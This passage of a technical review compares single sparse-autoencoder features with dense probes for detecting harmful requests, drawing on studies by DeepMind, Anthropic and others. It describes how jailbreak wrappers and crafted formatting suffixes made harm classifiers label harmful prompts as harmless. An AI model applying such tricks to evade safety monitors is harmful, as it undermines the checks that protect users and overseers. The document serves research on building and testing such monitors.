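A significant AUC also doesn't show that a feature responds to harm. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) looked for features that separate reasoning from other text in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. It kept the 100 features with the highest AUCs, all of which were at least 0.6 and significant after a Bonferroni correction. Inserting particular tokens into text was enough to activate 95 of them, so they responded to words that often occur in reasoning. A language model examined the other five more closely and judged them all to be confounds too. Harmful and harmless requests from different sources also differ in vocabulary, length and format, and a feature that responds to any of these would add to the count.

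The number of features that pass an AUC threshold depends on the dictionary as well as the model. If a second dictionary for the same model has twice as many features and the same share of them pass, the count doubles. Feature splitting can lower the count. A feature that is active on 80% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has an AUC of 0.90. If a larger SAE splits it into two features, each active on a different 40% of harmful requests, both have an AUC of 0.70. With a threshold between those values, the count falls from one to zero, although the two features together identify the same requests as the original.

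Whether one feature can match the dense probe depends on the best feature's AUC, and the number of features with an AUC above 0.8 gives little information about it. If 3,000 features exceed that threshold, the best could have an AUC of 0.82 or 0.999. Even an AUC of 0.999 would settle only the detection claim, and a few random directions also reach that AUC in the model with 50 dimensions.

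## Tests with random dictionaries and known ground truth

The random directions in the 50-dimensional model were theoretical. Researchers have since trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they know, and on real activations with part of the dictionary fixed at random values. These experiments found problems that can affect the single-feature score of any concept, but none used harmful requests, so we don't know how large each effect is for refusal.

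### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features, each a random direction. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the true number of features and sparsity. They measured each true feature's recovery by its highest cosine similarity with any decoder vector. The best of 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions would reach only about 0.34, so a cosine above 0.8 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

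In the simpler of two settings, all true features were equally frequent. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features per batch of activations instead of per activation, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a match above 0.8. Yet these SAEs explained about 67% of the variance.

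In the more realistic setting, some features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity here, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the dictionary. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a harm feature could easily be among the missing ones.

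Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features, but they think the artificial data produced this advantage, because TopK did not stand out on real activations. The true features in that data also occurred independently of each other, whereas features such as weapons and violence tend to occur together. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again matched the true features most closely. With 20 features active, its average best cosine was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

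### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can learn, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
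- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens of web text, with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The test concepts included people's professions, the sentiment of reviews and the programming language of code. For each concept they selected the feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. The table gives its average accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. (Where they tried two ways of drawing the random vectors, it gives the better result.)

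| Model, layer and SAE type | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.652 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.713 |
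| Llama-3-8B, layer 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.768 | 0.682 |

The paper's main comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, comes from the first row. The table as a whole does not fully support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match the trained SAEs. At layer 19, the trained JumpReLU SAE beats the best random version by 0.077. Across all random versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, even with only three seeds per version.

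It also matters which part of the SAE is random. The 0.69 comes from an SAE with a random decoder but a trained encoder. A feature's AUC depends on the encoder, so the SAE with a frozen encoder is the better null for detection. It scores 0.05 to 0.12 below the trained SAE, but its margin over guessing, averaged over the six rows, is still about 69% of the trained SAE's. Most of the single-feature accuracy therefore doesn't depend on learned encoder vectors, though a substantial part does.

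The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets each vector turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for a random vector to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction, including r. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that reachable cosine to about 0.31, but it lowered the accuracy in the first row only from 0.659 to 0.637. Soft-frozen SAEs also performed about as well as fully trained SAEs on two other common measures. With BatchTopK at layer 12, they scored 0.88 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to edit facts.

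Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of features some will correlate with a concept "by chance". The chance involved is the alignment in the 50-dimensional model, where a random direction lies partly along the difference between the classes. It cannot be luck on a small sample, because SAEBench, the benchmark they use, scores probes on held-out text. Dictionary size contributes less to this alignment than they suggest, since going from 16,384 to 73,728 random directions raises the best expected cosine with r by only about 9%. The distance between the classes matters more, and it differs from task to task, so the null has to use the same requests as the SAE under test.

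Similar average scores also do not mean that every learned feature is meaningless. Trained features could average 0.03 better across five types of task by being 0.15 better on one type and no better on the other four. The features for that one type would then be real discoveries, and a harm feature could be one of them. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

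### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can learn real information about harm and still have no single feature with a high AUC. One reason is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* examines a simple concept, the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope SAE had a feature for words that start with a lowercase l and another for words that start with a capital L. The researchers added features to a k-sparse probe one at a time and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

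When a harm feature splits into two that are active on separate requests, the best AUC and the number of features with an AUC above 0.8 can both fall, as in the earlier example. If the two features overlap, the number above 0.8 can rise instead. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, which gives an on-off AUC of 0.93. A larger SAE splits it into one feature for dangerous instructions and one for harmful texts, such as threatening letters. If each is active on 75% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, both have an AUC of about 0.87. The best AUC still falls, but the number of features above 0.8 rises from one to two.

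Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still looks like a feature for the whole concept. In one SAE, feature 6510 was active on most words starting with s, but not on "short", which had its own feature, 1085. The decoder vector of feature 1085 contained a little of the "starts with s" direction. Its cosine with the probe for that letter was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed this component, feature 1085 lost its large effect on the model's spelling of "short".

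The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the activation for a request about explosives has two perpendicular components of length 1, one for harm and one for explosives. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the feature activations add up to 2. A single feature whose decoder vector points halfway between the two components can reconstruct the same activation at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty is smaller. The SAE therefore tends to learn an explosives feature that includes harm, and a harm feature that is inactive on requests about explosives. In a toy model with four true features, absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another, but not when all four occurred independently. Harmful requests resemble the first case, since every request for help with a bombing is also harmful.

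If a quarter of the harmful test requests concern explosives and an explosives feature absorbs harm on those requests, an otherwise perfect harm feature is active on only 75% of harmful requests. Its AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.875, and the explosives feature has an AUC of 0.625. If features for fraud and hacking also absorb harm, and the three topics make up 45% of the harmful requests, the harm feature's AUC drops to 0.775 and no feature exceeds 0.8. On a test set without these topics, the harm feature would still have an AUC of 1.0. Switching off the harm feature would also have little effect on the refusal of requests about explosives, because the explosives feature supplies the harm component there.

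*A is for Absorption* reports feature absorption in every SAE tested, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. With one feature per letter, none of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the linear probe. We should expect the best single feature for a broad concept such as harm to fall short of the linear probe too, even if that feature is recognizable.

### Features that differ between training runs

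SAE training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. Runs with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty did.

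In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The 75% is not directly comparable to the 30% in Paulo and Belrose's example, because the model, the type of activation and the dictionary size all differ.

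Recurrence is strong evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the best match for a given feature among 16,384 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.14. The recurring features must also have moved further from their random starting values than a soft-frozen decoder allows. If two decoder vectors each keep a cosine of 0.8 with separate random starting points and otherwise turn towards the same direction, their cosine with each other is only 0.36. But a feature can recur without representing a broad concept, and some of the recurring features in GPT-2 responded to single words.

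The unstable features were less frequent and often responded to fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones. As a group, however, their decoder vectors spanned similar subspaces in different runs, so they weren't pure noise. This overlap suggests that each SAE had divided the same region along different axes.

Such a division would change single-feature AUCs. Suppose harm is one of two perpendicular directions in such a region, and scores are Gaussian with equal spread and no threshold. One SAE has a feature along the harm direction, with an AUC of 0.95, and another perpendicular to it, with an AUC of 0.5. A second SAE has two features, each at 45 degrees to the harm direction and each with an AUC of 0.88. The second SAE has a lower best AUC than the first, but it has two features above 0.8 instead of one. The sum of its two features has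 an AUC of 0.95, so both dictionaries contain the same information about harm.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in seven of ten models, the features most important to the model are less likely than others to recur in another run. It measures a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicts text when the feature is set to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. In five strongly affected models, including GPT-2, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match.

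The cause is massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature, or with many features whose other components cancel out, and each seed leads to a different set. Setting one of these features to zero breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature appears important. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

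This problem mainly affects researchers who select features by their effect on the model. It matters less for detection, where removing the dominant direction changed the average accuracy of probes on 20 selected features by less than one percentage point in every model. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B did not have the problem, and 87% and 92% of their most important features, respectively, recurred without any correction.

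An SAE can also explain nearly all of the total variance but much less of the variance in some directions. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If the refusal direction lies mostly outside the dominant one, such an SAE could reconstruct it poorly.

### New combinations of concepts

Jailbreaks often put a familiar kind of harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as a role-play. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) argues that linear probes and SAE encoders both tend to fail on new combinations of known concepts. If a model stores more concepts than it has coordinates, a boundary that is flat in concept space can be curved in activation space. A linear probe may still fit the training examples, because they contain only some of the possible combinations. For example, if role-play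 occurs only in the harmless training requests, the probe may partly use the absence of role-play as a sign of harm.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare linear and nonlinear methods using an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. A linear method needs about 20,000 coordinates to recover the concepts, while nonlinear methods need about 920. A typical model has about 4,000, enough only for the nonlinear methods.

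An SAE encoder is nonlinear, but it computes all feature activations in a single pass with fixed weights that it learned from the training combinations. Sparse coding instead searches separately for each activation x for the strengths hᵢ that minimise

½ ‖x − Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

where the dᵢ are the dictionary vectors. The search needs a dictionary, but no encoder that could have adapted to the training combinations.

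To test this, they generated artificial activations from up to 10,000 factors, and the task was to predict whether the first factor's strength exceeded 0.5. In training, this factor occurred only with factors from one half of the list, and in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test only with factors from the other half. Sparse coding with the true dictionary had an OOD accuracy of about 0.97 at every size. With a learned dictionary, it reached 0.92 for up to 500 factors, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, but it did worse than the probe with many more factors. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

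The learned dictionary was the main obstacle to recovering the factors. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the search while keeping its decoder vectors barely helped, because many of those vectors pointed in the wrong directions. TopK was again an exception with 100 factors, where its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions. With 5,000 factors, neither the SAEs nor the separate dictionary-learning method found the right directions.

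The reported failure of linear probes applies less to AUC than to accuracy. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also selected the best single feature on familiar combinations of factors and measured its AUC on new ones. This AUC fell towards 0.5 for SAEs as more factors were active at once, but stayed near 0.93 for the linear probe as the number of factors grew. The comparison favours the probe, because its outputs had been trained to match the individual factors. A new combination can shift all scores in the same direction, which makes a fixed cut-off wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so comparing AUC alone would miss this kind of failure.

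On real activations, sparse coding had only a small advantage. Over eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, its average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe on the full activation and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language. It is therefore unknown whether sparse coding would detect jailbreaks better than a linear probe.

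## Single features against dense probes on harmful requests

Jailbreaks are a practical way to test how classifiers handle new combinations of concepts, because a classifier can be trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. In a collection of informal research notes published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a test to compare single SAE features, small groups of features and a dense probe on the same harmful and harmless requests. The dense probe was almost perfect, and the features did worse. This result, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs.

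### The Google DeepMind test

The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. The label depends only on the request, so a harmful request is still labeled harmful even if a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests, so that some looked less harmful than they were. They also put potentially harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The out-of-distribution test used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks from those in the training data.

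| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (harmless ones) | AdvBench (harmful requests), requests that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and one adversarial suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts, "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words in the text, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |
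| Examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Where the jailbreaks differed in strength, the weaker ones went into the training data, which made the OOD test harder still.

Smith and colleagues probed layer 20, where results were most reliable. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best. It favours long requests, as in the earlier example of a feature active on 2% of all tokens. But request length probably explains little here, because the marker token that ends the user's turn did about as well on its own.

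The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation requests and about 0.999 on the OOD requests. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. The researchers show the single-feature AUCs only in plots, so exact figures are not available. Chance had almost no part in selecting the feature. If about half of the training requests were harmful, an unrelated feature's AUC would have a standard error of 0.009, and the best of 100,000 such features would typically reach only 0.54.

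A k-sparse probe with five or more features came close to the dense probe on familiar requests, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training set. On the OOD requests, these probes did distinctly worse, while the dense probe did almost as well as before. The researchers had expected the opposite. They got similar results whether they selected features by difference in average activation or by penalised regression.

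### Scattered or lost information

A single feature can fall short because the SAE spreads the relevant information over several features, or because the SAE leaves some of it out altogether. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂, which helps to separate these causes. Its score, up to a constant, is

w · x̂ = w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

so it can draw on every active feature at once. The table shows how much lower its AUC was than that of a probe on the original activation.

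| SAE | Training | Test, familiar requests | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar requests, the SAE features together contain nearly all the information the dense probe needs. The single feature's failure on these requests must therefore come from how the SAE divides that information among its features, and better reconstruction would not fix it.

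The OOD loss is much larger. The dense probe misranks about one pair of requests in a thousand, whereas the probe on the reconstruction misranks about one in 20 or 25. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. Alternatively, the reconstruction may still contain the information, but fitting the probe on the training requests may have given it the wrong weights. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the OOD requests would help distinguish these explanations.

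A few features could do well in training and then fail if some of them are active only on the harmless tasks in the training data. Suppose one feature is active on every request that contains dangerous text and on nothing else, and a third of the harmless requests are tasks with dangerous text in them. The feature's on-off AUC is ½ + (1 − ⅓)/2 = 0.83. Two more features, one for each harmless task in the training data, can cancel those false alarms and raise the AUC to 1.0. But the harmless tasks in the OOD requests ask for capitals or synonyms instead, and neither extra feature is active on those. With the same share of harmless tasks, the AUC falls back to 0.83. Smith and colleagues do not report that their probes failed this way, but the example matches the pattern of good training results with a few features and weaker transfer.

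### Training the SAE on chat data

The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that this hurt the SAEs' performance, so they finetuned them on real chats. The best single feature improved significantly, and overall the finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. On the OOD requests, the best single feature of a finetuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. This is the study's most favourable result for single features, and it means that the size of the gap depends on the SAE as well as the model.

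Other changes to the training had little effect. SAEs trained from scratch on chat data did about as well as finetuned ones. Resetting some of the features before finetuning, so they could learn new concepts, made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's own requests to the finetuning data. The last result is evidence against the idea that SAEs lack a good harm feature merely because harmful requests are rare in their training data, but it is weak evidence because the finetuning was short and the results were noisy.

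The choice of layer could matter too. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses many SAE features together to detect HarmBench requests without labelled training examples. In one model, the method's AUC was 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.956 at layer 25. A concept could have its own feature at one layer and be spread over many features at the next. A dense probe would be less sensitive to the choice of layer because it can add up many weak signals. A low single-feature AUC at layer 20 therefore does not rule out a better feature at another layer of Gemma 2 9B IT.

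### Competing explanations

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE represents each concept with one feature or a small cluster of features. A sparse probe would then select the relevant concepts and ignore accidental properties of the training set. They see several ways this reasoning could have gone wrong.

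Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. Or the combination may be simple, but the SAE may have learned some of the concepts badly or missed them. The SAE may also represent misleading cues just as well as the relevant concepts, so nothing would steer a sparse probe toward the relevant ones. The researchers guess that all three contribute. They also consider that people may disagree about what counts as harmful, but if the labels were vague, it would be surprising that the dense probe transferred so well.

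If the SAE learned the concepts badly, a better SAE could still produce a single harm feature, but if harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, more SAE training could produce one only by creating a feature for something the model does not represent as a single concept. The partial success of chat finetuning suggests that the original SAEs were at least part of the problem.

Later work supports the idea that the form of a request affects which features are active. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 prompts by adding context, formatting wrappers or small edits without changing the underlying request. In all 27 SAEs they tested, context and wrappers changed feature activity more than edits to punctuation or individual words did. They then trained linear safety classifiers on the SAE features of two models, using 1,800 prompts split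 into training, validation and test sets, and changed the form of the test prompts. Features that shifted consistently across variants moved the classifier's score more than other features with equally large weights did, 11 times as much in Gemma 3 4B and 17 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B.

A classifier that depends on a few features can therefore classify the same request differently because of a wrapper. Both classifiers used SAE features, so the experiment did not test whether a dense probe would have been more stable.

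Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that the DeepMind test provides little evidence about SAEs. He expects that sparse probes might not transfer much better than dense ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. He thinks the test examined the more general idea that classifiers transfer better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He would consider the test fairer if people decided which features a classifier may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted SAE results slightly below the dense probe's, but that a major gap implies the SAEs failed to find the right concepts, either because they are poor or because harmful intent is not a true concept.

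Marks's objection is a good one for transfer but weaker for the detection claim, which requires only that one feature separate the requests as well as the dense probe does. The best feature failed to do this on the training set, where transfer plays no part. The section on theory shows that a dense probe should do better on the training set, so the informative result is the size of the gap, which was large enough that the single feature could not fit the data.

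### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

An earlier result looked better for SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared classifiers on SAE features with classifiers on raw activations, for harmful and harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

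The comparison between classifiers on SAE features and classifiers on raw activations used two SAEs, one for a small 18-layer model and one with a million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, both trained on data with added biology text. The feature classifier was a logistic regression that could use any number of features, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. Its inputs were each feature's maximum activation over all tokens of the prompt. On synthetic prompts, it did about as well as the classifier on raw activations or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", the raw-activation classifier did slightly better with Claude 3 Sonnet.

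The largest difference appeared on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, meaning that they wrongly ranked 4% and 10% of pairs, respectively. In one example from Bricken and colleagues, the raw-activation classifier changed its label for a harmless question about the after-effects of pneumonia when the question was in text-message shorthand, while the feature classifier still labelled it harmless.

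These results don't show that a single feature is enough. The researchers also trained decision trees, which apply a short series of tests to individual features, to get a classifier that people can read. A simplified tree used three features, representing dangerous pathogens, airborne spread and keeping a pathogen alive. Each covers part of what makes a request dangerous. Even deeper trees did worse than the logistic regression.

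More surprisingly, a classifier trained only on the SAE's residual error, x − x̂, the part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct, did about as well as the classifiers trained on features and on raw activations. Good performance from the features therefore does not mean that the SAE has moved the information about bioweapons out of the error and into the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage is the reason, but they have not tested this. The sparsity penalty makes feature activations smaller than they should be. If every active feature is 10% too weak, the error contains a tenth of each feature's true contribution, in the same proportions as in the original activation. A linear classifier can compensate with larger weights, and its AUC does not depend on the overall scale. Shrinkage is less likely in the SAEs of the DeepMind test, because their penalty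 depends on how many features are active, not how strongly.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind tested single features and small groups, while Anthropic tested large groups. Anthropic also took each feature's maximum activation across the prompt, which gave its classifier about a hundred times as many active features as the last token alone would have. DeepMind's best dense probe already had an AUC of 0.999, so the features could barely improve on it, whereas a gain of 0.06 is possible over a probe with an AUC of 0.90.

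The SAEs were also trained on different data. Anthropic's best OOD result came from an SAE built for biology, with 90% biology text in its training mix. The extra biology data improved the feature classifier on every dataset except "human". DeepMind's finetuning data covered general chat, and adding harmful requests to it did not clearly help. An SAE trained on far more data on harmful requests might do better, but it would lose part of the appeal of SAEs, which is that one dictionary should serve many purposes.

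The most important difference is probably the dense baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Anthropic also took the maximum over tokens for each coordinate of the raw activations. This is reasonable for an SAE feature, because a high value means roughly the same thing at any token, but single coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning. If the maximum of coordinate 17 comes from the third token and that of coordinate 18 from the ninth, the pooled vector combines values from different activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly.

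A better dense baseline can learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention-pooled probe with two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where the weights aₜ = softmax(q · xₜ) are positive and add up to 1

The vector q sets the weight of each token t, and v is an ordinary linear probe on that token. The comparison used 60 datasets chosen at random from the collection. SAE probes on the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens beat it on 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When both methods could use either a last-token or a pooled probe, the figure fell to 8.7%.

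These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the comparison depends on only a few cases. The direction is still clear, because more than half of the apparent advantage from pooling disappeared when the dense probe could also use all tokens. Anthropic's bioweapons prompts may be one of the few datasets where SAE probes do win, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the data.

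Features also generally handle translation poorly. In the living-room task, the feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on altered ones, most likely because the alteration was a translation into French. The feature was not active at all on the French phrase. A classifier with many features can combine some that respond to English with others that respond to a concept in any language, but a single feature has to cover every form of the request alone.

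### Scarce data, rare classes and wrong labels

A dictionary of concepts can add little to a dense probe trained on plenty of clean data, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage of SAEs under harder conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of randomly flipped labels from 0 to 50%. Their baselines were logistic regression, regression on the directions of greatest variance, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all using the full activation. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features.

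For scarce data and unequal classes, they again used validation data to select methods, with and without SAE probes among the candidates. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, so they compared an SAE probe on 128 features directly with logistic regression. On average over the 113 datasets, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement under any of the three conditions. The selection procedure chose an SAE probe on up to 40 datasets at a time, partly because many methods had perfect validation scores when there were very few training examples, and ties went to the SAE probe. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same overall result, though SAE probes did better on a few datasets.

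The collection includes toxic comments and hate speech, but not harmful requests to a chat model or refusals. It supports the DeepMind result indirectly, by making it less likely that SAEs failed there because of some peculiarity of the data. (The sparse classifier in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, which did better on adversarial requests, remains an exception.)

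Single features can classify narrow concepts almost perfectly. One feature had an AUC of 0.989 at distinguishing places in Italy from places in other countries. Smith and colleagues likewise interpret the results as better for simple datasets where the SAE has one highly relevant feature, and worse for subtle ones. Harmful intent covers many subjects and depends on what the user wants done with a text, so detecting it is more like the subtle tasks than like identifying a place's country.

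In one case, a single feature was more accurate than larger probes on mislabelled data. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one SAE feature with an AUC of 0.76 seemed to respond to bad grammar. Many of its apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote as the true label. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. On those sentences, the single feature beat a probe on 128 features, which clearly beat logistic regression on the full activation.

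A probe with many weights can learn labelling errors that a single-feature classifier cannot. But all the classifiers had about the same overall accuracy against the corrected labels, so the single-feature classifier must have made more mistakes on the sentences that were originally labelled correctly. This could matter for harmful requests, where people often disagree about labels, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them.

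### Artefacts that features reveal

A feature's AUC can be high because of how the dataset was assembled. In an early version of the DeepMind test, one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only Alpaca contained questions, and that the harmful examples were all instructions. If 40% of the harmless requests are questions and none of the harmful ones are, a feature that detects only question marks has an AUC of 0.70 when its sign is reversed, even though it contains no information about harm. They also found other formatting differences, such as requests that end in brackets, and standardised the data before running the comparison.

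Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues from the uncleaned data and transferred worse. The reported gap may therefore understate the value of SAEs for someone who starts with messy data, even though it correctly measures their value as classifiers.

Bricken and colleagues found an artefact with more serious consequences in their synthetic data, where requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and italics, occurred mostly in harmless prompts. The feature classifier had learned to treat a feature for such formatting as evidence of harmlessness. The researchers wrote three suffixes that strongly activate this feature and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier each classified almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless. Both had learned the same shortcut, but the researchers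 found it through the feature. Suffixes based on the coordinates with the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier, mostly phrases of thanks, worked far less well.

Dense probes can also expose such problems. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 that responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They also found the punctuation cue by running a dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. SAE features make the search easier because public databases already describe many of them, and because the features can reveal a second or third cue that a single probe score would hide.

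The artefacts also show that when a feature is selected for its AUC, its description may refer to something real that happens to differ between the two sources. A test that puts the same text under both labels, as DeepMind did with its harmless tasks, protects against this better than different sources alone.

### How reliable the near-perfect dense score is

Many studies use a harmful dataset as one class and Alpaca as the other. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes on 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 Alpaca instructions, and warns that a probe may use differences in source, topic or phrasing because each label comes from one dataset. This problem applies to dense probes as much as to features. The DeepMind test is less open to this objection because it includes dangerous text with both labels and the dense probe kept its score on new sources.

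Dense probes do much worse on some datasets than on others. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe with 100 training examples of each kind had a cross-validated AUC of about 1 on easily separable data. On a harder pooled test, with 2,000 training examples, a learned direction had an AUC of 0.806 and the difference in means 0.741. A single feature may match a dense probe with an AUC of 0.8 and still not be a good detector of harm, so the gap between the two is meaningful only alongside the dense probe's score.

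*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that the refusal direction, computed as a difference in means, was almost useless for telling benign prompts from harmful ones that the model had refused. On about 86,000 prompts for Gemma-2-2B, its AUC was only 0.546. A logistic regression on 50 selected SAE features had an AUC of 0.657, and one on all 2,301 features active in the data had about 0.67.

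So r does not always set the upper limit. But the comparison does not show that features beat a dense probe, because none of its three classifiers was a logistic regression on the full activation. Such a probe can use directions that the difference in means misses, as the example with request length showed. The low score also contrasts sharply with the AUCs above 0.969 that *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports for harm directions in Gemma 3 models. That paper found that the direction depends on how researchers extract the activations, so a direction taken from one dataset or token may do badly on another.

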